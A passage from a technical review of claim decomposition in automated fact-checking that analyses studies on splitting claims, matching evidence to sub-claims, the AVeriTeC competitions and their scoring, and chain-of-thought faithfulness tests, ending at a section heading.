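Hu and colleagues explain their mixed results as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original text and $k_d$ the average complexity of its parts. Let $e_r$ be the chance that a single search returns misleading evidence, $E_r$ the accumulated chance over all the parts, and $E_d$ the chance of an error in the split. The accuracy on whole texts is then $A(k_o)(1-e_r)$, and the accuracy with splitting is $A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$. If $1-E$ stands for $(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$, splitting helps only when

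$$\frac{A(k_d)}{A(k_o)} > \frac{1-e_r}{1-E}.$$

Suppose a single search fails 5 percent of the time and splitting raises the total noise to 15 percent. To break even, the judge then has to be about 12 percent more accurate on the parts than on the whole. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 60 percent on whole texts to 75 percent on parts improves overall accuracy from 57 to about 64 percent, while a strong judge that goes from 85 to 90 percent lowers it from about 81 to 76.5 percent. A judge that is already right on more than 89.5 percent of whole texts can't gain, because it would need more than 100 percent accuracy on the parts.

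The formula is a useful way to think about the results, but Hu and colleagues did not measure $E_d$ or $E_r$, so it can't predict when splitting a claim will improve accuracy. It also equates the judge's accuracy on one part with its accuracy on the whole claim, although mistakes on different parts compound when the verdict requires every part to be true.

To test the role of complexity, they lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that came before them in the article. Splitting had lowered MiniCheck's score by 3 to 9 points on the original claims, but it raised the score by 0.1 to 1 point on the longer texts. They also cut the FELM answers into short claims, and there splitting lowered MiniCheck's score by 1 to 3 points. The direction of both changes supports the trade-off, but the evidence from the longer texts is weak because each text kept the original claim's label, even though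 the added sentences might have been unsupported. Some of those labels were probably wrong, which may help explain why MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0 to 55.5.

### How fine is too fine?

In their most detailed experiment, Hu and colleagues joined between one and nine single-sentence claims from BingChat into one text and had GPT-4o split it into an exact number of statements. The table gives part of their results as F1:

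| Sentences in the text | Not split | 3 statements | 6 statements | 9 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only lowered F1. Splitting longer texts raised it at first, but the gain shrank as the number of statements grew. Hu and colleagues suggest producing fewer statements than the text has sentences. The FactScore prompt splits far more finely, producing an average of four statements per WiCE claim. Because F1 is affected by how many texts the judge accepts, part of the pattern may again come from changes in that number.

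The best number of facts per statement also seems to depend on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, gave several small models statements that contained different numbers of facts. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on statements with one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on statements with two, and a fine-tuned T5 model on statements with four. They measured confidence because most of the statements had no correct label. Confidence usually rose with accuracy, but not always. When they trained a model to split claims in ways that raised the checking model's confidence, confidence rose on claims written by ChatGPT, but accuracy barely improved.

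Two studies can both test "decomposition" and mean quite different things by it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same machine-written biographies. The average number of statements per biography that matched the original text ranged from 20 to 42, depending on the method. The share of statements that the evidence supported, a common measure of how factual a text is, also changed with the method.

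Splitting too little also causes errors. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a common failure was to leave a statement with several parts unsplit and then accept it on evidence for only some of those parts.

The largest reported difference between simple and complex claims comes from *CREDENCE* (2026), which used a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for verification. Splitting added 0.2 points of accuracy on FEVER's simple claims and 25.8 points on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The SciFact gain is hard to interpret because the verdict on each claim was the majority label among its parts. *CREDENCE* explains the gain with a claim about neuron degeneration, in which splitting isolated the deciding statement. But one statement out of three can't determine the majority label on its own. A claim with two true parts and one false part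 would count as supported, so the gain may depend on which claims the dataset contains.

### Giving each part its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested whether splitting a claim works better when each part comes with its own evidence. They used 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified, and marked the shortest passages that justified each label.

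Qwen3-14B then judged about 274 rumours as true or false. This part of the study left out rumours whose own label was "unverified". The direct condition was closer to chain of thought than to direct verdict prediction, because Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model and the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict.

| What the model read with the claim | Correct sub-claim labels included? | Macro-F1 |
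|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | – | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | No | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | Yes | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its hand-picked passages | No | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, each with its hand-picked passages | Yes | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasise the last row, which is significantly better than direct judgment. They conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches the parts and the labels are reliable. But in that row, the model was given the correct label for every sub-claim. With the same hand-picked passages but no labels, it did worse than without splitting. The experiment therefore doesn't show that matching evidence to parts improves verdicts by itself. The labels added 0.078 with hand-picked passages and only 0.006 with repeated evidence, so labels and matched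 evidence seem to work in combination.

The hand-picked passages may have hurt performance because they replaced the rest of the evidence. About a third of the sub-claims were unverified, often because the articles contained nothing about them, so the model had little or no evidence to read for these. The model also lost the surrounding text, which could have helped it judge how the parts fit together.

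Even correct sub-claim labels didn't always determine the verdict. One rumour was that a Germanwings plane carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Three of its four sub-claims were true, and the fourth was false because 150 people were on board. The rumour as a whole is labelled true, but a rule that requires every sub-claim to be true would reject it.

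The other two datasets had no hand-picked passages or sub-claim labels, so Akhter and colleagues could only test splitting with all the evidence repeated after every sub-claim. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has 6 to 10 sources per claim, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, which has one source per claim, the drop from 0.737 to 0.725 was not statistically significant. The design may explain part of the fall on MMM-Fact. Repeating all the sources makes the input very long, and the experiments cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens, so the model could have lost some of the later sub-claims or their evidence.

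### Wrong labels and missing labels

A working system has to predict the sub-claim labels. When Qwen3-14B predicted them, the verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.596 with hand-picked passages and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The drop from 0.627 to 0.596 doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the two scores come from different sets of claims. The predicted labels cover only a test portion of 240 sub-claims. Judging from the percentages in the paper, these belong to 78 rumours, of which about 55 are labelled true or false. The 0.627 comes from all 274 claims.

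The gap between 0.596 and 0.434 is more informative, because both scores come from the same small set and the gap is about four times the variation between runs. Always answering "true" would score about 0.415 on those 55 rumours, barely below the model's 0.434 with repeated evidence and predicted labels. With hand-picked passages, the model could apparently discount some of the wrong labels. But people had chosen those passages to justify the correct labels, and a real system wouldn't have that help.

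With hand-picked passages, the graph neural network's labels led to nearly the same score as Qwen's, although the network answered "unverified" more than twice as often. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the kind of errors the network made. On sub-claims that had a true or false answer, the two were about equally accurate when they gave one of those labels, at 62.5 percent for the network and 64.6 percent for Qwen. They differed mainly in how often they used "false". Qwen passed on about 58 "false" labels, roughly 42 of them wrong, while the network passed on about 13, roughly 11 of them wrong.

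A wrong "false" label pushes the final model towards the wrong verdict, while an "unverified" label lets it judge from the evidence. By abstaining, though, the network missed nearly all the false sub-claims.

The evidence that abstaining does less damage is weak. Results varied widely between runs, the test covered only about 55 rumours, and with repeated evidence the network's labels did as badly as Qwen's, at 0.442. The reported precision and recall also imply about 51 false sub-claims in the test set, while the paper's description of the set implies about 21. A better test would keep Qwen's labels, change only the least confident ones to "unverified", and measure whether the verdicts improve.

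### Finding the evidence for each part

*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) also matched evidence to parts, but the model could still see the whole source. Eight models checked language-model-written statements against a source text. The full prompt told the model to split the statement, find a passage that supports or contradicts each part, label each part as supported, contradicted or neutral, and accept the statement only if every part was supported. The plain prompt asked only whether the statement agreed with the source.

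They added the steps one at a time on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The table averages their results over the datasets:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 74.1% |
| Split into parts | 73.3% |
| Split, with three labels instead of two | 75.0% |
| Split, three labels, and find a passage for each part | 76.4% |

Eliav and colleagues call the effect of splitting alone a marginal improvement, but on average it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The gain came from the steps that made the model examine the source more closely. In a manual check of 40 examples, two reasoning models handled the evidence correctly for about 70 percent of the parts under the plain prompt and for 97 to 98 percent under the full one. This may explain why matched evidence helped here but not in the rumour experiment without labels, since here the model pointed to a passage while still having access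 to the rest of the source.

The results also give only partial support to the idea that strong judges don't benefit. On the full datasets, four reasoning models gained an average of 3.8 points and four ordinary models gained 1.9, perhaps because reasoning models are better at following a long procedure. But QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 gained more than 5 points each, much of it on a dataset where they had done unusually badly with the plain prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.0. Even among reasoning models, the better ones seem to have less to gain.

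A strong judge can also become less accurate when it has to work through every part. Madhwal and colleagues found in their memory tests that frontier models sometimes answered the original question correctly but failed one of the subquestions leading to it. They suspect that the models reached the right answer by a shortcut. Forced decomposition removes the shortcut, so the trace reflects what the model knows more accurately, but the final answer can be worse.

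### What the verdict is supposed to measure

A study's result sometimes depends on its labelling criteria. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, compare an answer with a reference text, either by splitting the answer into claims or by judging it as a whole using a list of criteria. The models judged answers to questions rather than claims for fact-checking, but the comparison with supplied evidence is similar.

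Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one was 0.5 to 3.3 points better than judging the answer as a whole when the wrong answers were common misconceptions. It was 7 to 16 points worse on one dataset and 2 to 7 points worse on another when the faulty answers were correct but left out half of the reference. Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer omits. On the first of those two datasets, splitting the reference instead and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 points better than judging the answer as a whole.

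Zhang created the incomplete answers by deleting half the material, so the test strongly favours methods that detect omissions. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand under a more lenient standard, splitting the answer did better than judging it whole for every model tested, but only by one or two answers.

A claim about US gun deaths can mislead by leaving out the rate, and splitting the claim can't reveal the omission. Studies that use claims like this should find less benefit from splitting than studies whose false claims contain plain errors.

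### From statements to questions

Hu and colleagues left question-based pipelines for future work, so applying their results to those pipelines requires care. The basic trade-off should carry over, because each extra question adds a chance of a bad search or a wrong answer, and a claim with a single fact gains little from the extra questions. The effect of the judge's strength probably carries over too, since Madhwal and colleagues found the same pattern with questions.

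The best number of statements probably doesn't apply to questions, because one open question, such as who bought the Tesla stock and when, can cover the same content as several statements.

Of the four splitting errors, ambiguity carries over to questions most directly, since a question about "the bacterium" is as unclear as a statement about it. Omission depends on whether the model asks about every part of the claim, such as whether France cancelled the visas because of Khan's criticism. Altered meaning should be less harmful. A statement that Marcos did not found the World Bank turns a false claim into a true one, but the question "Did Marcos found the World Bank?" makes no claim, and a final model that reads both the question and the answer can still interpret a "no" correctly.

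The findings on evidence matter most for factored decomposition. If a system gives each question's context only a short passage, it could lose surrounding text, and that loss may have hurt Qwen3-14B on the rumours. If it gives each context all the evidence, it processes the same text many times, although the evidence doesn't accumulate in one very long input. When all the questions share one context, the evidence has to appear only once, and the model can point to the relevant passage for each answer. Eliav and colleagues also tried a version of this with questions, in which the model wrote questions about the statement, answered each from both the statement and the source, and compared the answers. This improved on the plain prompt too, which is more direct evidence for questions than any of the results on sub-claims.

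The argument for abstaining should also apply to questions, since answering "unknown" is equivalent to labelling a sub-claim "unverified". Written answers have an advantage over labels because they can show how serious an error is. If the number of people in the Germanwings rumour is labelled "false", the final model can learn only that something is wrong, whereas the answer "144 passengers and six crew" shows that the rumour was off by two.

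## Does decomposition help when the evidence must be found?

Question-answer decomposition probably helps when a system has to find its own evidence, but published results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. Each question can also serve as a search query. For the Pelosi claim, searching for the Facebook post's wording may return mostly copies of the post, while searching for who made the Tesla trade and when could turn up a financial disclosure. That disclosure alone may improve the verdict, even if the system reasons no better than before.

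### Separating search from reasoning

One extra experiment would separate the two effects. It keeps the passages that the questions found, drops the questions and answers, and has the same model predict the verdict directly from the passages. Let $A(c,d)$ be the accuracy when a system searches with the claim and judges directly, $A(q,d)$ the accuracy when it searches with questions but still judges directly, and $A(q,p)$ the accuracy when it also writes question-answer pairs before the verdict. The total gain then splits into two parts:

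$$A(q,p)-A(c,d)=\big[A(q,d)-A(c,d)\big]+\big[A(q,p)-A(q,d)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from search and the second is the gain from reasoning. If a full pipeline raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent and a direct judge with the same passages reaches 69 percent, the questions helped mainly as search queries, and the question-answer pairs added only one point.

Setty and Setty used questions only as search queries, which comes close to isolating their effect on retrieval, and the results were mixed. Comparisons with fixed evidence come closer to isolating the effect of question-answer pairs on the verdict, and there the pairs usually didn't help a small model. The two results can't simply be added together, because the fixed evidence wasn't gathered with the questions being tested.

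### How AVeriTeC represents evidence

Most research on the full task uses AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. One annotator read the fact-checking article, wrote questions, answered them from web pages, and chose a verdict. The search tool was meant to show only pages from before the claim, and the fact-checking article itself could not serve as evidence. A second annotator then chose a verdict from only the claim and the question-answer pairs. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. The dataset excludes claims whose verdicts still differed after that.

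This check makes the evidence more reliable, but it also biases the dataset towards decomposition because it keeps only claims that a person could settle from question-answer pairs. Direct verdict prediction might have had an advantage on some of the excluded claims.

A second set of annotators wrote new question-answer pairs and verdicts for 100 claims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance means picking among four equally likely labels, the two sets of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71 claims. A system with an accuracy in the low seventies therefore matches the reference verdicts about as often as a second group of people does, so differences between systems at that level are hard to interpret.

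### Do questions find better evidence?

For 20 claims, the original AVeriTeC study checked by hand whether a Google search found the necessary evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, later added two more conditions for the same claims:

| Search queries | Claims with the necessary evidence |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 6 of 20 |
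| Claim and machine-written questions | 9 of 20 |
| Annotators' questions | 16 of 20 |
| Every query used to build the competition's document collection | 19 of 20 |

Machine-written questions helped with three more claims, which could be chance in such a small sample. They came from BLOOM, a 2022 model, and a current model would probably write better ones. The annotators' questions helped far more, but the annotators had read the finished fact-check and knew what to look for. In ClaimDecomp, human questions also found evidence better than machine-written ones under most scoring methods.

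The last row matters for the AVeriTeC competitions. The organisers gave participants a "knowledge store" of roughly a thousand web documents per claim, so that nobody had to pay for a search engine. They built it by searching with the claim, machine-written questions, and the annotators' questions and answers, and then added the annotators' own sources. A system that searches this collection with only the claim still benefits from those questions.

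### A score that favours question-answer pairs

AVeriTeC gives credit for a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. In the original version, a word-overlap measure called METEOR compared the submitted pairs with the reference pairs. An algorithm then matched the two sets one to one so as to maximise the total similarity, and the evidence score was the average over the reference pairs:

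$$u=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference pairs, and $m_i$ is the METEOR similarity between reference pair $i$ and the submitted pair matched to it, or 0 if pair $i$ has no match. A verdict counted only if $u$ was at least 0.25.

The formula makes it hard for a direct judge to score well. Suppose the reference has three pairs and a system submits its evidence as one paragraph. The paragraph can match only one pair, so the other two score zero. Even if its similarity to the matched pair is 0.6, $u$ is only 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the system gets no credit for a correct verdict. Splitting the same paragraph into three questions and answers could raise $u$ above the threshold without adding any information.

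The rules of the first AVeriTeC competition didn't require question-answer pairs, but most teams used them. The organisers, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), found in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that submitting each of the baseline's questions three times instead of once raised its evidence score by two points and its overall score by half a point. Only the first ten pairs for each claim counted. Four of the top five teams averaged between nine and ten pairs per claim, and the other averaged more than twelve.

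Human annotators would often have failed the test too. When the two groups annotated the same 100 claims, their question-answer pairs had an average similarity of only 0.22, below the threshold, often because they had used different sources or wording. In the 2024 competition, the automatic score had almost no correlation with human ratings of a sample of the submitted evidence, either for coverage of the reference evidence (0.005) or for relevance (0.008). A high AVeriTeC score from that year is therefore weak evidence that a system's questions found better evidence.

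### InFact asks before it searches

The winner in 2024 was InFact, with a score of 63 percent against 11 percent for the baseline. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024) describe six stages in *INFACT*:

1. The model restates the claim, using its date, author and source to fill in missing context.
2. It writes ten questions.
3. For each question, it writes one or more search queries, and each query returns five documents from the knowledge store.
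4. It reads the documents one at a time, starting with the most similar, until one of them answers the question. If none does, the system drops the question.
5. It summarises the remaining pairs, notes what information is missing, and gives a verdict.
6. It writes a short justification.

Dropping a question keeps the model from making up an answer, but it also leaves the final stage with no record that the answer is missing. If no document showed whether Biden's order covered the entire federal fleet, that question would be dropped, and the model giving the verdict would have to detect the gap itself. This may be one reason why InFact, running on GPT-4o, correctly labelled only 8 of the 35 "not enough evidence" claims in the development set. ClaimCheck instead passes a note about each unanswered question to the model that gives the verdict.

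Rothermel and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the system on the 500 development claims. The table shows verdict accuracy, with no requirement on the evidence:

| Version | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict from memory | 67.0% | 36.2% | 52.6% |
| Questions answered from memory, no search | 67.0% | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Search from the claim, no questions | 52.9% | 54.8% | 68.8% |
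| Full InFact | 61.8% | 60.2% | 72.4% |

Always answering "refuted" would score 61.0 percent, so the full system clearly helped only GPT-4o. With Llama 3, both versions that used search scored lower than predicting the verdict directly without search.

GPT-4o scored 71.0 percent without any search when it wrote questions and answered them from memory. That was 18.4 points higher than when it predicted a verdict directly, and searching for evidence added only another 1.4 points, or seven claims. Some of the 18.4-point gain came from committing to an answer more often rather than from better reasoning. Given only the claim, the GPT models often answered "not enough evidence", which is the right label for just 7 percent of the claims, and they did this less after working through questions. Llama 3 already tended to commit to an answer, and it gained nothing from the questions. All three models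 had also trained on data extending into 2023, so they may have seen many of the fact-checks.

The 2024 evidence test measured word overlap, so answers the system had made up scored almost as well as evidence it had found. GPT-4o scored 58.8 when its answers came from documents and 53.0 in the version without search, when they came from memory.

The version that searched from the claim comes closest to separating the questions' effect on search from their effect on judging. But removing the questions changed both, and probably also the amount of text that the final stage read. Any of these changes could have caused the drop from 72.4 to 68.8 percent.

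### AIC CTU searches before it asks

A much simpler system from the Czech Technical University, described in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024), came third with 50.4 percent. It searches with the claim itself and writes the questions afterwards, so the questions don't guide the search.

The system first cuts the documents into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and finds the 40 chunks closest in meaning to the claim. Many of these are likely to repeat each other, so it picks ten, one at a time, each time choosing the chunk $D_i$ with the highest value of

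$$\lambda\,\text{Sim}(D_i,Q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S}\text{Sim}(D_i,D_j).$$

$Q$ is the claim, $S$ is the set of chunks already picked, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The first term rewards similarity to the claim, and the second penalises similarity to a chunk already in the set. The penalty gives the search some of the variety that different questions would bring. But the search can't find a document about something the claim only implies unless that document also resembles the claim.

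GPT-4o then receives the ten chunks, each with the text before and after it, and ten similar training claims with their annotated question-answer pairs. In one call, it writes up to ten question-answer pairs with a source number for each, rates its agreement with each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5, and gives a final verdict. The decomposition therefore happens in a single context, and because the model has read the sources before it writes the questions, it can choose questions that they answer. This helps organise the evidence but is a poor way to discover what is missing.

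Ullrich and colleagues found that the last few questions were often redundant or irrelevant, as expected when the score doesn't penalize extra question-answer pairs. Removing the training examples and the ratings lowered the test score from 50 to 47 percent. They didn't test a version that gave a verdict without writing pairs, so their results don't show whether the pairs helped.

### Comparing the two designs

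InFact scored 12 points more than AIC CTU on the test set, which seems to show that questions should come before the search. Verdict accuracy on the development set gives a different impression. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same knowledge store, and together with InFact's reduced version they fill three of the four cells needed to separate search from reasoning:

| | Direct verdict | Pairs, then verdict |
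|---|---|---|
| Search from the claim | 68.8% (InFact without questions) | 72% (AIC CTU) |
| Search from the questions | not tested | 72.4% (InFact) |

The two full systems, InFact and AIC CTU, were equally accurate, but their AVeriTeC scores on the same claims were 58.8 and 42. Nearly all of that gap therefore came from how well their evidence matched the annotators' wording. That measure had almost no correlation with human ratings, so the gap doesn't show that InFact's evidence was better.

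The table suggests, but does not establish, that writing pairs adds about three points and searching with questions adds almost nothing. AIC CTU gave its model ten solved examples for every claim, from which the model could have learned how often each verdict is correct. Someone had already used good questions to build the knowledge store, which reduces the benefit of asking them again. And if GPT-4o can reach 71.0 percent without any documents, these claims are a poor test of which search finds better documents. The missing cell would be easy to fill, because it only requires running InFact's search and giving the retrieved passages to a direct judge.

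The systems differ more clearly in cost. InFact with GPT-4o cost about $0.46 per claim, while AIC CTU cost about $0.08, or $0.04 with a discount for requests that can wait. The simpler design looks like the better choice for someone who needs only a verdict and has a good document collection.

One result hints that searching with the claim would work less well for a new rumour that nobody has checked yet. The knowledge store for the newer 1,215 test claims mistakenly included some pages published after the claims, including fact-checks. AIC CTU, which searches with the claim, scored 45 percent on the 1,000 older claims and 55 percent on the newer ones, while InFact rose only from 61 to 64. A fact-check usually repeats the claim it examines, so searching with the claim should be especially good at finding one. The newer claims were also somewhat easier for most teams, so leaked fact-checks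 may explain only part of AIC CTU's rise.

### What changed in 2025

For the second competition, Akhtar and colleagues collected 1,000 new claims from 2024 and limited teams to models with public weights that could check a claim in about a minute on a single graphics card. They also replaced the word-overlap measure. A language model now splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks whether the submitted evidence supports each one. The score is the share of supported facts,

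$$s_{\text{recall}}=\frac{\text{reference facts supported by the submitted evidence}}{\text{all reference facts}},$$

and a verdict counts only if this share is above one half.

Format should matter much less under this rule, because a single paragraph can support several facts at once. Writing questions was also optional, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) notes, although all the systems still used questions and answers to reach a verdict. The new score correlates better with human ratings, at about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. But it still depends on which evidence the annotators recorded. If they recorded that South Africa ranked ninth in Africa for alcohol consumption, evidence that the average person there drinks 7.1 litres may be just as useful, but it doesn't support the fact about the ranking.

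The change reversed much of the ranking. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, list the old and new scores for seven of the eight systems, including the baseline:

| System | What it searches with | Reference facts covered | 2025 score | Old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | The claim | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| HUMANE | Invented fact-checking articles | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| SANCTUARY | Questions and invented answers | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
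| FZIGOT | Questions, in several rounds | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| EFC | Questions | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Checkmate | Questions and invented answers | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Baseline | Invented fact-checking articles | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OldJoe | Several queries per question | 0.39 | 0.15 | not listed |

Under the old score, the baseline would have won and AIC CTU would have come fifth of the seven. Neither of the top two systems under the new score used questions to search. HUMANE instead used a model to generate hypothetical fact-checking articles about the claim, then searched for real documents that resembled them.

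Questions may still help with search. Akhtar and colleagues point out that every system drew on a knowledge store that questions had helped to build, and that searching the open web with the claim alone had found enough evidence for only 6 of 20 claims. The systems also differed in more than their use of questions. Ullrich and Drchal attribute their win mainly to the amount of text their model read, up to about 60,000 characters per claim, while the baseline worked with single sentences. HUMANE had the largest verdict model and was the only team to fully fine-tune its verdict model.

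AIC CTU now ran on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. With the same retrieved documents, turning on its reasoning raised the development score only from 0.41 to 0.42. The model wrote question-answer pairs either way, so this is a little more evidence that free reasoning and written questions have much the same effect.

*SANCTUARY* (Dharamvaram and Hakak, 2025) shows that better evidence doesn't always lead to better verdicts. In this system, a small model first guesses the verdict from memory, then writes questions and passages that might answer them. The system uses both as search queries, and a second model reads the results and gives the verdict. On 100 development claims, replacing both models with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of reference facts covered from 0.52 to 0.61 but lowered verdict accuracy from 53.5 to 50.7 percent. The sample is too small to show that Gemini was a worse judge.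 Still, the AVeriTeC score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, so a reader who saw only that score would think the system had improved at fact-checking.

No system in 2025 scored above 0.10 on claims labeled "not enough evidence", although unanswered questions should help identify such claims. Some teams never predicted the label, which is a sensible way to gain points when only 4 percent of the claims have it. In real use, a system that did this would give a firm verdict on every claim that the evidence can't settle.

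### Numerical claims

Numerical claims are a natural case for decomposition into questions, because a figure can be correct and still not support the claim. All the systems in the 2025 competition did poorly on numerical claims, averaging 0.16, compared with 0.30 for claims about events and properties. *QUANTEMP* (Venktesh, Anand and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 15,514 numerical claims.

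One example is the claim that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. A search using the claim's wording finds a news report with the same figure, but the report applies the increase to only 8 million households, or 6.5 percent of the nearly 122 million in the bottom three income groups. A checker whose questions include how many families would pay more is likely to notice this, while one that only compares the dollar amounts would probably accept the claim.

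Venktesh and colleagues searched Google with each claim and with questions from two decomposition methods, ClaimDecomp and ProgramFC. They worried that searching with the claim alone would return too narrow a set of pages, often about claims already checked. They removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and kept 423,320 snippets. Their best system reached a macro-F1 of 58.3, while always answering "false" would score about 24.

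The collection pools the results of both kinds of search, so a higher score on it doesn't show which kind was responsible. However, it would be a good place to test their effects separately. One could rank the same snippets by their similarity to either the claim or the questions, give the same number from each ranking to one verdict model, and then add the answers in a second step. Excluding fact-checking sites also makes it harder for a system to succeed just by finding a published verdict.

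### How much can better evidence do?

The largest estimate of the value of evidence comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested direct verdicts from 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or "not enough information", without writing subquestions. The models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the scores.

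Ordinary models answering from memory had a macro-F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. The reasoning models that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by only 0.06 on average, and one did worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but it didn't help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. A curated database of PolitiFact article summaries helped most, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given nine summaries per claim.

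DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment is too easy to support that conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being checked was among the nine in 98 percent of cases. A model could get the right label by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. The problem was milder with web search, where GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers.

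The results show that access to a finished fact-check helps far more than extra reasoning, which is useful to know when a claim has been checked before. But we can't infer much from them about new claims, for which a system has to reach a verdict from documents that don't state one. Removing the verdict line from the summaries, or the fact-checking sites from the search results, would give a better estimate of how much evidence helps. Comparing claims with questions as search queries under those conditions would show whether decomposition helps to find that evidence.

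## Are questions and answers a more faithful record than chain of thought?

Questions and answers are probably a more faithful record than chain of thought if the model answers each question in a separate context. The main evidence is one 2023 study, which tested ordinary question answering rather than fact-checking. When the model wrote all its questions and answers in one context, they were more faithful than chain of thought on one test and less faithful on another. No published study seems to have run these tests on the questions and answers behind a fact-check verdict, so the evidence that this applies to fact-checking comes from related experiments.

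### Three ways to test a trace

Faithfulness tests measure whether changing something also changes the final answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed two tests that alter the reasoning itself.

One test is to cut a finished chain of thought down to its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and have the model answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the rest of the chain probably made no difference.

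The other test inserts a mistake into the chain of thought. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. In one example, 30 percent of an imaginary population own a TV, 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that has at least four. The right answer is 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. The inserted mistake changed 24 to 20. The model then calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67 percent. The mistake changed the model's answer, so the model was using its chain of thought.

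Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced a third test, which adds a biasing hint to the prompt and leaves the reasoning unedited. The user might suggest a wrong answer, or the correct choice might be "A" in every worked example. If the hint lowers accuracy and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

Lanham and colleagues ran their two tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows six of these sets. Scores in the last two columns run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the chain of thought.

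| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting short | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
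| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues found that, except on TruthfulQA, the better the model did on a task without reasoning, the less its answer depended on the reasoning it wrote. They suggest that a model relies on its chain of thought when it can't do the task otherwise. If that holds for fact-checking, a written trace should affect the verdict least for short claims with clear evidence, which a model can already judge directly. They also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

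In these tests, an answer that stays the same after the reasoning is cut doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the model could have settled on the answer early and still described its reasons correctly. If the answer changes, that rules out only one way the reasoning could be unfaithful. The tests also don't measure whether the reasoning is true. In the TV example, the model passed because its answer followed from a wrong number in the reasoning, though the answer was wrong.

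### The 2023 comparison

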